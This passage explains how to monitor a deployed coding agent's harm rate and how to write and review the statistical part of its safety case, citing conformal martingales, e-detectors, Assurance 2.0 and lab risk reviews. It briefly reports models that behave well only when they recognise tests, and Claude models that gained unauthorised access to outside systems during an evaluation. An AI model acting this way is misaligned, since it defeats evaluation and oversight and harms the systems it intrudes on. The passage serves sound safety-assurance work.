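Some monitors test whether anything has changed, and others test whether harm exceeds a limit. Conformal test martingales are a common tool for detecting change. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe how they work:

1. Give each new case a score for how unusual it is.
2. Calculate a p-value, the share of scores so far, including the new one, that are higher, with ties broken at random.
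3. Bet on the p-value, for example by multiplying the money by 1.5 − p.
4. Raise an alarm when $1 has become $20.

If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the multiplier averages 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%. After a change, nine cases in a row with p-values around 0.05 are enough to raise an alarm.

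This monitor needs no harm labels if its score depends only on the request, for example on the number of database commands involved. But a surge of harmless database queries would trigger it, and it may not detect an agent with a steady harm rate of 3 per 1,000, because a steady harm rate is compatible with exchangeability.

WATCH reduces unnecessary alarms by reweighting earlier cases to match current ones. In the sepsis example, it should not raise an alarm for a somewhat younger group of patients, because the model saw many young adults in training, but it should for a much older group or a new microbe that is dangerous to children. A second martingale tracks only the inputs and starts the reweighting when they shift. If the main martingale raises an alarm while the inputs look unchanged, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. The guarantee depends on correct weights,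 and Prinster and colleagues have added a key assumption that earlier versions of their theory omitted.

For a safety claim, the more relevant question is whether harm is too high. The method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average loss since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the loss in earlier test data by more than a chosen tolerance. A fixed limit can replace the bound from test data. The method needs labels for some cases, and those labels may arrive late. It allows the data to drift but assumes that cases are independent, which is doubtful when the system's outputs affect the data it later receives.

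*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) drops the independence assumption by testing the alarm null, that the conditional risk never exceeds the limit. It uses the earlier betting game with the assumed risk set at the limit, and bets only that the true risk is higher. The coding agent's alarm, which doubles the money at each harm, is one such bet. In experiments on images, satellite photographs and ship turbines, comparing the running average loss with the limit gave too many false alarms. The betting monitors kept to their false-alarm limit but took longer to detect violations.

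A bet that starts at the beginning of the quarter may have lost nearly all its money by the time something goes wrong. Suppose the agent causes 0.8 harms per 1,000 tasks for 150,000 tasks, and then the rate jumps to 2 per 1,000. By the time of the jump, the doubling bet has shrunk to about $10⁻²⁹, and it would typically need another 180,000 tasks to reach $20.

An e-detector avoids this delay by starting a new $1 bet at every task. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that each of these e-processes tests for a change at one possible time. The detector raises an alarm when the total value of the bets, or the value of the largest one, reaches a threshold A. Before any change, each bet is worth at most $1 on average, so the total after t tasks averages at most t dollars. The first false alarm therefore takes at least A tasks on average. With A set to 800,000, the number of tasks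 the agent handles in a year, the total would cross the threshold roughly 12,000 tasks after the jump, in less than a week. In exchange, the developer gives up the 5% limit on the probability of ever having a false alarm. *E-detectors* (2022) develops the method without assuming a particular distribution for the data.

| Monitor | What an alarm means | Labels needed | Conditions for the guarantee |
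|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal test martingale | Something changed | None if scores use only inputs | Exchangeable scores |
| WATCH, from Prinster and colleagues | A change that reweighting cannot absorb | Outcomes, if the scores use them | Correct weights |
| Risk tracking, from Podkopaev and Ramdas | Average loss is above the baseline plus a tolerance | Some, possibly late | Bounded loss, independent cases |
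| Risk monitoring, from Timans and colleagues | Risk exceeded the limit at some point | One after each decision | Bounded loss |
| E-detector | Depends on the bets inside it | Those the bets use | Bets that are fair or unfavourable before the change |

None of these monitors counts a harm that an engineer prevented. If safeguards improve while the agent gets worse, the loss can stay flat.

### The monitor that never stopped firing

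Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a conformal test martingale inside a working pipeline. Three forecasting models, with no further training, each predicted the next 96 steps of five real data series, including traffic, weather and electricity. A small adapter corrected the forecasts as true values came in, and the martingale monitored the adapter's errors. After an alarm, the adapter learned faster for 50 steps and partly reset its estimate of its uncertainty. Han and Qu fixed the design and the criteria for success before running any experiments.

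| Data | Runs with at least one alarm | Most expected if scores were exchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial exchangeable scores, no adapter | At most 1 of 60 | 3 |
| Artificial data without drift, full pipeline | 60 of 60 | 3 |
| Real series | 135 of 135 | About 7 |

The real series may have changed over time, so some of those alarms could be genuine, and the 135 runs replay only five series. The middle row is therefore the strongest evidence of false alarms, because its data did not drift, yet every run had between 33 and 42 alarms, the first within 67 steps. The monitoring code worked properly on exchangeable scores, but the pipeline did not produce them.

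The alarms also made the forecasts worse. During a difficult stretch of the weather series, the monitor fired every 5 to 10 steps, which kept the response switched on. With one forecasting model, the monitor made the error at the worst step 12 times as large and raised the average error over the whole series from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With the other two models, all six runs ended early because the errors passed a safety cut-off. In all three runs on artificial data that did drift, the adapter took longer to adjust with the monitor than without it.

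The useful part of the system was a rule that limited how much the adapter learned from isolated extreme errors. It cut the damage from such errors about tenfold and needed no statistical guarantee. Replacing the martingale with e-detectors did not help, because they raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. At a threshold of 10,000, one type of e-detector raised a median of 320 alarms per run, compared with the one to five expected from the run lengths.

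### Why it kept firing

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, published a follow-up in October that isolates two causes in artificial data.

Each label covered 96 steps and shared 95 of them with the next, so a single surprising value raised 96 scores in a row. With a scorer that was given the truth, a standard martingale crossed its alarm threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when labels did not overlap, and in 58 or 59 of 60 when they did. A rolling seven-day harm rate for the coding agent, updated daily, would have the same problem because consecutive values share six days of data.

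The adapter was also still learning how noisy the data were, so its scores rose gradually and looked like drift. In the simulation without drift, all eleven versions that learned the noise level with the usual 500-step warm-up raised alarms in all 60 runs, while the eight versions that held it fixed did so in 1 to 3 runs. Extending the warm-up to 2,000 steps eliminated the alarms.

Neither discovery solved the monitor's problem on real data, where it still fired in all 45 runs with the noise level fixed. The errors of the original forecasting models, with no adapter, also crossed the threshold in all 45 runs, so successive forecast errors were already related. A standard martingale and WATCH each crossed its threshold in all 180 saved runs, although at most 9 crossings would be expected under exchangeability. Han and colleagues tried WATCH with only one set of input features, so a different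 configuration might do better.

Using only every 96th score cut the number of runs with alarms from all 45 to 10 or 11, but made the monitor very slow to react to real changes. The adapter adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors looked normal again, while the original model's errors stayed at 14 to 17 times their usual level. An e-detector applied to every 96th error from the original model raised an alarm after 43 of 45 real changes and in 8 of 45 runs without a change. Its median delay was 405 steps when labels arrived immediately. Its formal guarantee still did not apply because the errors were not exchangeable.

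Knowing that an alarm was correct was not enough to choose a response. The next table shows the error after each response, relative to leaving the adapter alone, when labels arrived immediately.

| What had happened | Stop the adapter learning | Return to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Temporarily corrupted labels | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| A lasting real change | 1.42 | 6.66 |

The alarm could not distinguish the two situations. The coding agent's developer would face a similar problem if the recorded harm rate jumped. Returning to an earlier version of the agent would help if the agent had got worse, but not if a grader update had caused the jump.

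### Rehearsing the alarm and its response

These results suggest a procedure to follow before relying on a monitor:

1. Run the complete pipeline, including the grader, any retraining and the response, on data with no harmful change, and count the alarms.
2. Write down what will happen after an alarm, and test that response separately from the detector.
3. Limit how often the response can run and how much it can change.
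4. Keep a comparison that the response does not affect, such as a fixed version of the agent running in a sandbox on a random sample of tasks.

The developer can rehearse a monitor of change by shuffling last quarter's log, which makes the input exchangeable, and checking whether the pipeline still raises alarms. Han and colleagues' pipeline raised alarms in all 60 runs on shuffled data. A second rehearsal should keep each customer's sessions in their original order, since shuffling would hide any dependence between tasks. For a monitor of harm, the developer can replace the real labels with artificial harms at a rate of exactly 1 per 1,000. If 59 independent rehearsals of a full quarter produce no alarm, the false-alarm rate under those conditions is below 5% with 95% confidence. If the plan allows for one alarm, the same bound requires 93 rehearsals. The 60 runs that Han and Qu used for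 each test are therefore just enough if none of them raises an alarm.

Suppose the response to an alarm is to send all database tasks to engineers for two days. Database work is 5% of about 2,200 tasks a day, so each response gives the engineers about 220 extra tasks. If the monitor behaves as intended and can trigger only one response a quarter, false alarms add an average of at most 11 tasks a quarter. If it fires hundreds of times, as Han and Qu's did, the engineers will end up doing all the database work. Capping automatic responses at three a quarter limits the extra work to about 660 tasks a quarter, even if every statistical assumption fails.

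The cap would be dangerous if it also stopped people from reacting to real harm, so later alarms should go to an engineer with the authority to shut the agent down. While the engineers handle the database tasks, the agent's logged harm rate will fall even if nobody has fixed the fault. The sandbox sample should keep including database tasks so the developer can check the repair before giving that work back to the agent.

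## Writing and reviewing the statistical part of a safety case

A developer who has a bound on the harm rate and a monitor that has passed its rehearsals must then describe both in the safety case. The writer can easily turn a valid bound into an invalid claim at this stage, because omitting any of its conditions to make a sentence more readable broadens the claim beyond what the data support.

Suppose reviewers label all 200,000 of version A's tasks and find 160 destructive actions. The developer could then write:

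> Version A of the coding agent, with its permission filter on, carried out 200,000 customer tasks between 1 July and 30 September 2026. Reviewers read every task and found 160 unauthorised destructive actions, as defined in Appendix 1. The average conditional harm rate over these tasks was below 1 in 1,000. The developer finalised the test, which splits a stake between two bets, on 30 June. The test has at most a 5% chance of ever wrongly supporting such a claim, however often the developer checks the results. The conclusion does not hold if reviewers missed three or more destructive actions.

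Shorter versions are tempting, but each of these goes beyond the data:

| Overstated version | What it adds | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent takes destructive actions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks." | Later versions, later months and new kinds of work | A frozen version, a defined population and a stated limit on change |
| "There is a 95% probability that the agent is safe." | A probability for this particular agent, and every other kind of harm | A prior that the developer can defend, and separate evidence on other harms |
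| "No customer faces a risk above 1 in 1,000 per task." | A bound for each customer | Enough labelled tasks from every customer |

The third version could be badly wrong even though the supported claim is true. If one of 40 equally large customers had suffered 50 of the 160 harms, its own rate would be 10 per 1,000.

The wording also depends on how the developer collected the labels. For example, the earlier bound of 0.83 per 1,000 from a 10% sample of unflagged tasks applies to the share of harmful tasks in the log and is valid for only one look at the data. A developer who bases a claim on this bound would have to state both limits and the sampling rule.

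### What the 5% refers to

The 5% error level describes the procedure. If many developers used the same bets on agents at or above the limit, at most 5% of those agents would ever pass. This does not mean that version A, having passed, has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on how many unsafe agents developers submit.

Suppose developers submit 100 agents. The unsafe ones have a harm rate exactly at the limit and pass 5% of the time, while the safe ones have a rate of 0.8 per 1,000 and pass 80% of the time.

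| Unsafe agents among the 100 | Unsafe agents that pass | Safe agents that pass | Share of passing agents that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 72 | 99% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 40 | 94% |
| 90 | 4.5 | 8 | 64% |

Every row of the table uses the same test. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain confidence using a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are wrong one time in 20, and they describe the resulting 95% as a property of the forecasting process. But that figure corresponds to the last column of the table, not to the error level. It depends on the climate as well as the forecaster, since anyone in a desert could reach 95% by predicting sunshine every day.

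### Giving each assumption its own evidence

The mathematics behind the bound proves that if certain assumptions hold, the procedure gives a false assurance at most 5% of the time. In the safety case, each assumption becomes a sub-claim with its own evidence, so that a reviewer can challenge it separately.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The log contains every task that version A carried out | The task count matches billing, and test commands arrive in the log | A customer route that bypasses the logger |
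| The labels are correct | Second readings, and a trial on tasks known to be harmful | A kind of deletion that reviewers don't recognise |
| No outcome influenced whether a task counted | A dated record of every exclusion | Exclusions that follow incidents |
| The developer fixed the bets before the first outcome | A dated copy that an outsider holds | No copy older than the first label |
| Every task ran on version A with the filter on | The version and filter status in each record | An unannounced update by the model's supplier |

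The developer should also work out how wrong each assumption can be before the conclusion changes. In the running example, labelling errors matter most. The two bets end the quarter with $37, and the claim needs $20. Each additional harmful task multiplies the money by about 0.8, so the evidence supports the claim with 162 harms but not with 163. The total would reach 163 if reviewers had overlooked three destructive actions in 200,000 tasks. A single test planned for the end of the quarter would have tolerated up to 176 harms, or 16 overlooked ones, so being able to check every week uses up most of the margin for labelling errors.

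Reviewers who found 160 harms and missed at most two would have a miss rate of at most about 1.2%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, they would have to catch every harm in a trial of about 240 tasks known to be harmful. That trial has its own 5% error level, so the two tests together could give a false assurance up to 10% of the time. Allotting 2.5% to each test would bring the total back to 5%, but the bets would then have to reach $40, and they have reached only $37. The developer could plan an uneven split in advance for the next quarter, but lowering the agent's harm rate would do more good.

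Missing labels cause a similar problem. When Anthropic scanned its training environments for bad incentives, the scan failed to run on 4% of them, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR became considerably less concerned after Anthropic had people check that the unscanned environments looked no worse than the rest. If 4% of the coding agent's tasks had no label, those 8,000 tasks would contain about six harms at the average rate, enough to overturn the claim. The developer could restrict the claim to the labelled tasks, but only with evidence that the missing labels were unrelated to the outcomes.

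### Recording doubts with Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed a method called Assurance 2.0 for organising arguments of this kind. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) reports that existing safety arguments worked poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning, and proposes building every argument from five standard types of step. Each step can have a side-claim, which states what must be true for the step to be valid. The assumptions in the table above are side-claims to the step that infers the bound from the record of 160 harms.

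In this method, the developer first builds the argument for the claim, then searches for defeaters (specific reasons to doubt it), and finally decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. A defeater can contradict the claim itself, for example if customers reported 230 deletions in the same quarter. It can undermine the evidence, for example if reviewers spent five seconds on each task. It can also undermine the link between the evidence and the claim, for example if the supplier replaced the model in August, so that the record mixes two versions. While a defeater remains unresolved, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on that claim count as unsupported.

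Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a hypothetical safety case about cyber misuse. The claim was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It rested on sub-claims about monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and shutting the system down, and on a side-claim that these activities follow one another without delay. The evidence for the shutdown sub-claim was a successful test of the emergency protocol, with a side-claim that the test represented real conditions. The defeater was evidence that staff would not follow the protocol under pressure. The same doubt applies to the rehearsals recommended for the coding agent's monitor, since an engineer who withdraws the agent in a drill may hesitate when a large customer depends on it.

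### Should the whole case have one probability?

A single probability for the whole safety case would be convenient for an executive deciding whether to release the agent. It could also show when the developer has done enough work and which doubt to investigate next. Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to calculate this probability. The first multiplies the probabilities of all the parts. The second adds up the doubts (1 minus each probability) and subtracts the total from 1. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but adding doubts doesn't require it, because the chance that at least one part is false never exceeds the sum of each part's chance of being false.

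For the seven-day claim, they assumed confidence of 60%, 90% and 80% in the evidence for the three sub-claims, along with some doubt about the side-claims. Multiplying the confidence levels gave an overall confidence of 20%. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. To reach 95% for this fragment, which has only seven parts, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part.

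Overall confidence falls as an argument gains more parts. With 99% confidence in each part, overall confidence is 93% for seven parts and 61% for fifty. A developer who divides an argument into more steps so that reviewers can check it may therefore end up with lower overall confidence than one who leaves it vague.

Many practitioners distrust such numbers. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), cited by Barrett and colleagues, reports interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom had negative views of quantitative methods. The only one with a positive view had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could supply useful probabilities for them. An earlier review by Graydon and Holloway found that proponents usually illustrated these methods with examples instead of testing whether they worked, and that some of the methods gave implausible results. Bloomfield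 and Rushby expect their method to avoid these problems because it assigns probabilities only after checking the argument's logic. Even so, they use the probabilities only to compare arguments or decide where to direct effort, and give little weight to their absolute values. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats their view that no single measurement can capture confidence.

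A cruder alternative is to count how many doubts have been resolved. If the developer has identified six defeaters and resolved five, the score is written 5|6 and read as "five out of six". *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* notes that this is not an ordinary probability. The score also gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one.

A single probability also may not show where the confidence came from. Barrett and colleagues describe measures of how much the evidence adds, such as the probability of the claim after seeing the evidence minus its probability before. In the earlier example of conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor's prior belief accounted for 90 percentage points of the final 95%, and the 830 harmless tasks added only five.

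It is best to leave the overall probability out of the coding agent's safety case. The 5% error level can't simply be entered into the multiplication as 95%, because it is not the probability that the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a developer who wants to establish a probability about the system should state it in the claim and argue for it explicitly. The limit of 1 in 1,000 is already part of the claim. The case can then list the assumptions alongside it, with how wrong each would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

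### What the laboratories put in numbers

In its risk reports, Anthropic mostly grades catastrophic risk in words. In February 2026, it rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons low, with substantial uncertainty. In April, it rated the overall risk from a more capable model, Mythos Preview, very low but higher than for earlier models. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, it described catastrophic alignment risk as low instead of very low, because recent cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain.

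A reader cannot tell whether "low" risk is twice as high as "very low" risk or a hundred times as high. The scale also mixes the level of risk with uncertainty about it. Mowshowitz writes that the individual claims in Anthropic's August report lead to a rating of "very low", which Anthropic raised to "low" as a precaution. If Anthropic had reported an estimate and an upper bound, it could have shown that the estimate stayed the same while the bound rose.

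In its review of the sabotage report, METR pointed out that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how often or in what form misaligned behaviour would have to occur to suggest dangerous goals. METR called this a minor issue, but it would be fatal to a statistical claim, because without a limit there is no hypothesis to reject.

The review rated the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and METR's own agreement separately, so METR could agree that the risk was very low while finding significant problems with the argument. METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This informal deployment data covers only harms that somebody would notice and trace to the model, and nobody has stated how many uses it represents.

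METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the evidence was sufficient. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its rating of very low risk from automated research. METR had much greater access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. There it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The rating "low" is broad enough to be compatible with either view of whether they had.

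OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra compares the model with its predecessor by counting flags on simulated coding tasks, but these counts do not bound either model's harm rate. The study of deployment simulation is closer to the running example because it gives an error level for its claim about new kinds of misbehaviour and states the assumptions behind that claim.

Verbal ratings are defensible for catastrophes that have never happened, because there are no events to count and the rule of three would require more cases than anyone could collect. They are harder to justify for events such as unauthorised deletions, which a developer can define, count and compare with a limit.

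Anyone assessing catastrophic risk also has to argue that they have considered the right threats. Anthropic's August report lists eight pathways by which misalignment could lead to catastrophe and concludes that this threat modelling is sufficient. Mowshowitz objects that ruling out eight threats is weak evidence about a ninth if the developer chose the eight and prepared for each of them. The same objection applies to testing an agent on tasks that shaped it.

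### Systems that leave the same record

No statistical method can distinguish two agents that are equally likely to produce each possible log. A test's verdict depends only on the log, so the test passes both agents equally often. If only one of them is safe and the test passes unsafe agents at most 5% of the time, it also passes the safe one at most 5% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to agents whose logs differ only slightly. Suppose one agent behaves exactly like a safe agent except on a rare server configuration, where it always deletes the customer's data. If that configuration occurs in 1 in 1 million tasks, it has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in a quarter's 200,000 tasks. If it doesn't appear, the two agents' logs look alike, so a test that passes the faulty agent at most 5% of the time can pass the safe one at most 23% of the time (5% + 18%). To give the safe agent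 an 80% chance of passing under the same 5% limit, the developer would need about 1.4 million tasks, or seven quarters of data. No amount of past data is enough if the configuration doesn't exist yet.

This limit matters for AI systems because of evaluation awareness, a system's ability to detect that it is being evaluated. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test produces the same test results as one that always behaves well. As mentioned earlier, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all conventional evaluations as tests. METR disagreed with the sabotage report mainly because evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the report's alignment tests. Anthropic's August assessment lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

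Deployment data help because they come from real use, but they cover only conditions that have already occurred. Tests are also not always separate from real use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during an evaluation. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

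Claims about conditions the log doesn't cover need another kind of evidence. One option is a control that works however the model behaves, such as keeping backups where the agent's credentials cannot delete them. The developer can inspect and attack the control directly instead of inferring its effect from the agent's good behaviour. The other option is to keep monitoring the agent and be ready to withdraw it.

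### Keeping the case up to date

A dynamic safety case is one that the developer revises as new evidence arrives, with set conditions under which a claim lapses. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes safety cases as an ongoing process. Its hypothetical developer wants to keep below a threshold the risk that an AI assistant helps novices cause large-scale harm. The developer's argument combines a cautious forecast of the risk one month ahead with a commitment to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the forecast approaches the threshold. After release, a red team keeps looking for ways around the safeguards, and the developer uses its results to update the forecast.

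Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden failure of all safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took about three months to pass the threshold, because novices need a long time to attempt this kind of harm. That delay would give the developer time to respond. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and much of the evidence underlying their argument is expert assessment. They leave threats that unfold too quickly for the developer to respond as an open problem.

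A coding agent can delete a database in seconds, so the developer cannot respond in time to prevent the first harm after a fault appears and can only limit the total. If the harm rate jumped to 2 per 1,000 tasks, as in the monitoring example, the e-detector would typically raise an alarm after about 12,000 tasks and 24 harms. Each day that passed before someone withdrew the agent would add about four more. The safety case should give these numbers and name the person who can withdraw the agent. Relying on monitoring and withdrawal is reasonable for harms that customers can repair, but not when a single loss would be irreversible.

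The conditions under which the claim lapses should be as specific as the claim itself. For the coding agent, they could include any new version, any change to the permission filter, an alarm from the monitor, or growth in database work from 5% to more than 6% of tasks. Monitoring adds its own uncertainty to the case because a developer cannot be sure of detecting a kind of harm that nobody has foreseen, as Barrett and colleagues point out.

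Some developers also have a legal duty to monitor. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, following a documented plan.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer's access determines which assumptions they can check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. To review the claim about the coding agent, an outsider needs at least the dated plan, the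 complete log and permission to draw a fresh sample from that log.

Preparing for an outside review can expose gaps in the evidence. Anthropic first looked for the cybersecurity incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and found three. While assembling material for METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained the fourth incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity. A confidence interval calculated from the first 141,000 transcripts could not have accounted for the missing ones, so a reviewer should check that the log is complete before checking any formula.

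| Question | Visible sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Is the log complete? | The task count differs from billing, or test commands never arrived |
| Does the claim name the version, period, population and event? | It refers to "the agent" or "safe" without defining either |
| Does the bound cover the quantity in the claim? | A bound on last quarter's log appears as a forecast, or an average appears as a promise to every customer |
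| Could this amount of data support the claim? | There are fewer than 3/p0 cases |
| Did the developer fix the plan before seeing results? | The oldest copy of the plan is newer than the first label |
| Does the method allow for every look at the data? | A weekly dashboard shows the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors |
| Did outcomes influence which tasks counted? | Exclusions follow incidents, or harmless tasks get their labels sooner |
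| Did every case have a known chance of review? | Some traffic had no chance, or someone filled in the probabilities afterwards |
| Are the labels accurate enough? | Nobody tested the reviewers or grader on known harms, or worked out how many misses would change the result |
| Does the error level cover every test behind the claim? | Several 5% tests support one "95%" claim, or the developer reports only the best of several versions |
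| Could any result have counted against the claim? | The case gives no harm rate at which the developer would have withdrawn it |
| Do test results apply to real use? | The model can recognise the tests, and nobody has compared them with deployment |
| Will someone act if conditions change? | The claim has no expiry conditions, the alarm has never had a rehearsal, or nobody has the authority to withdraw the agent |
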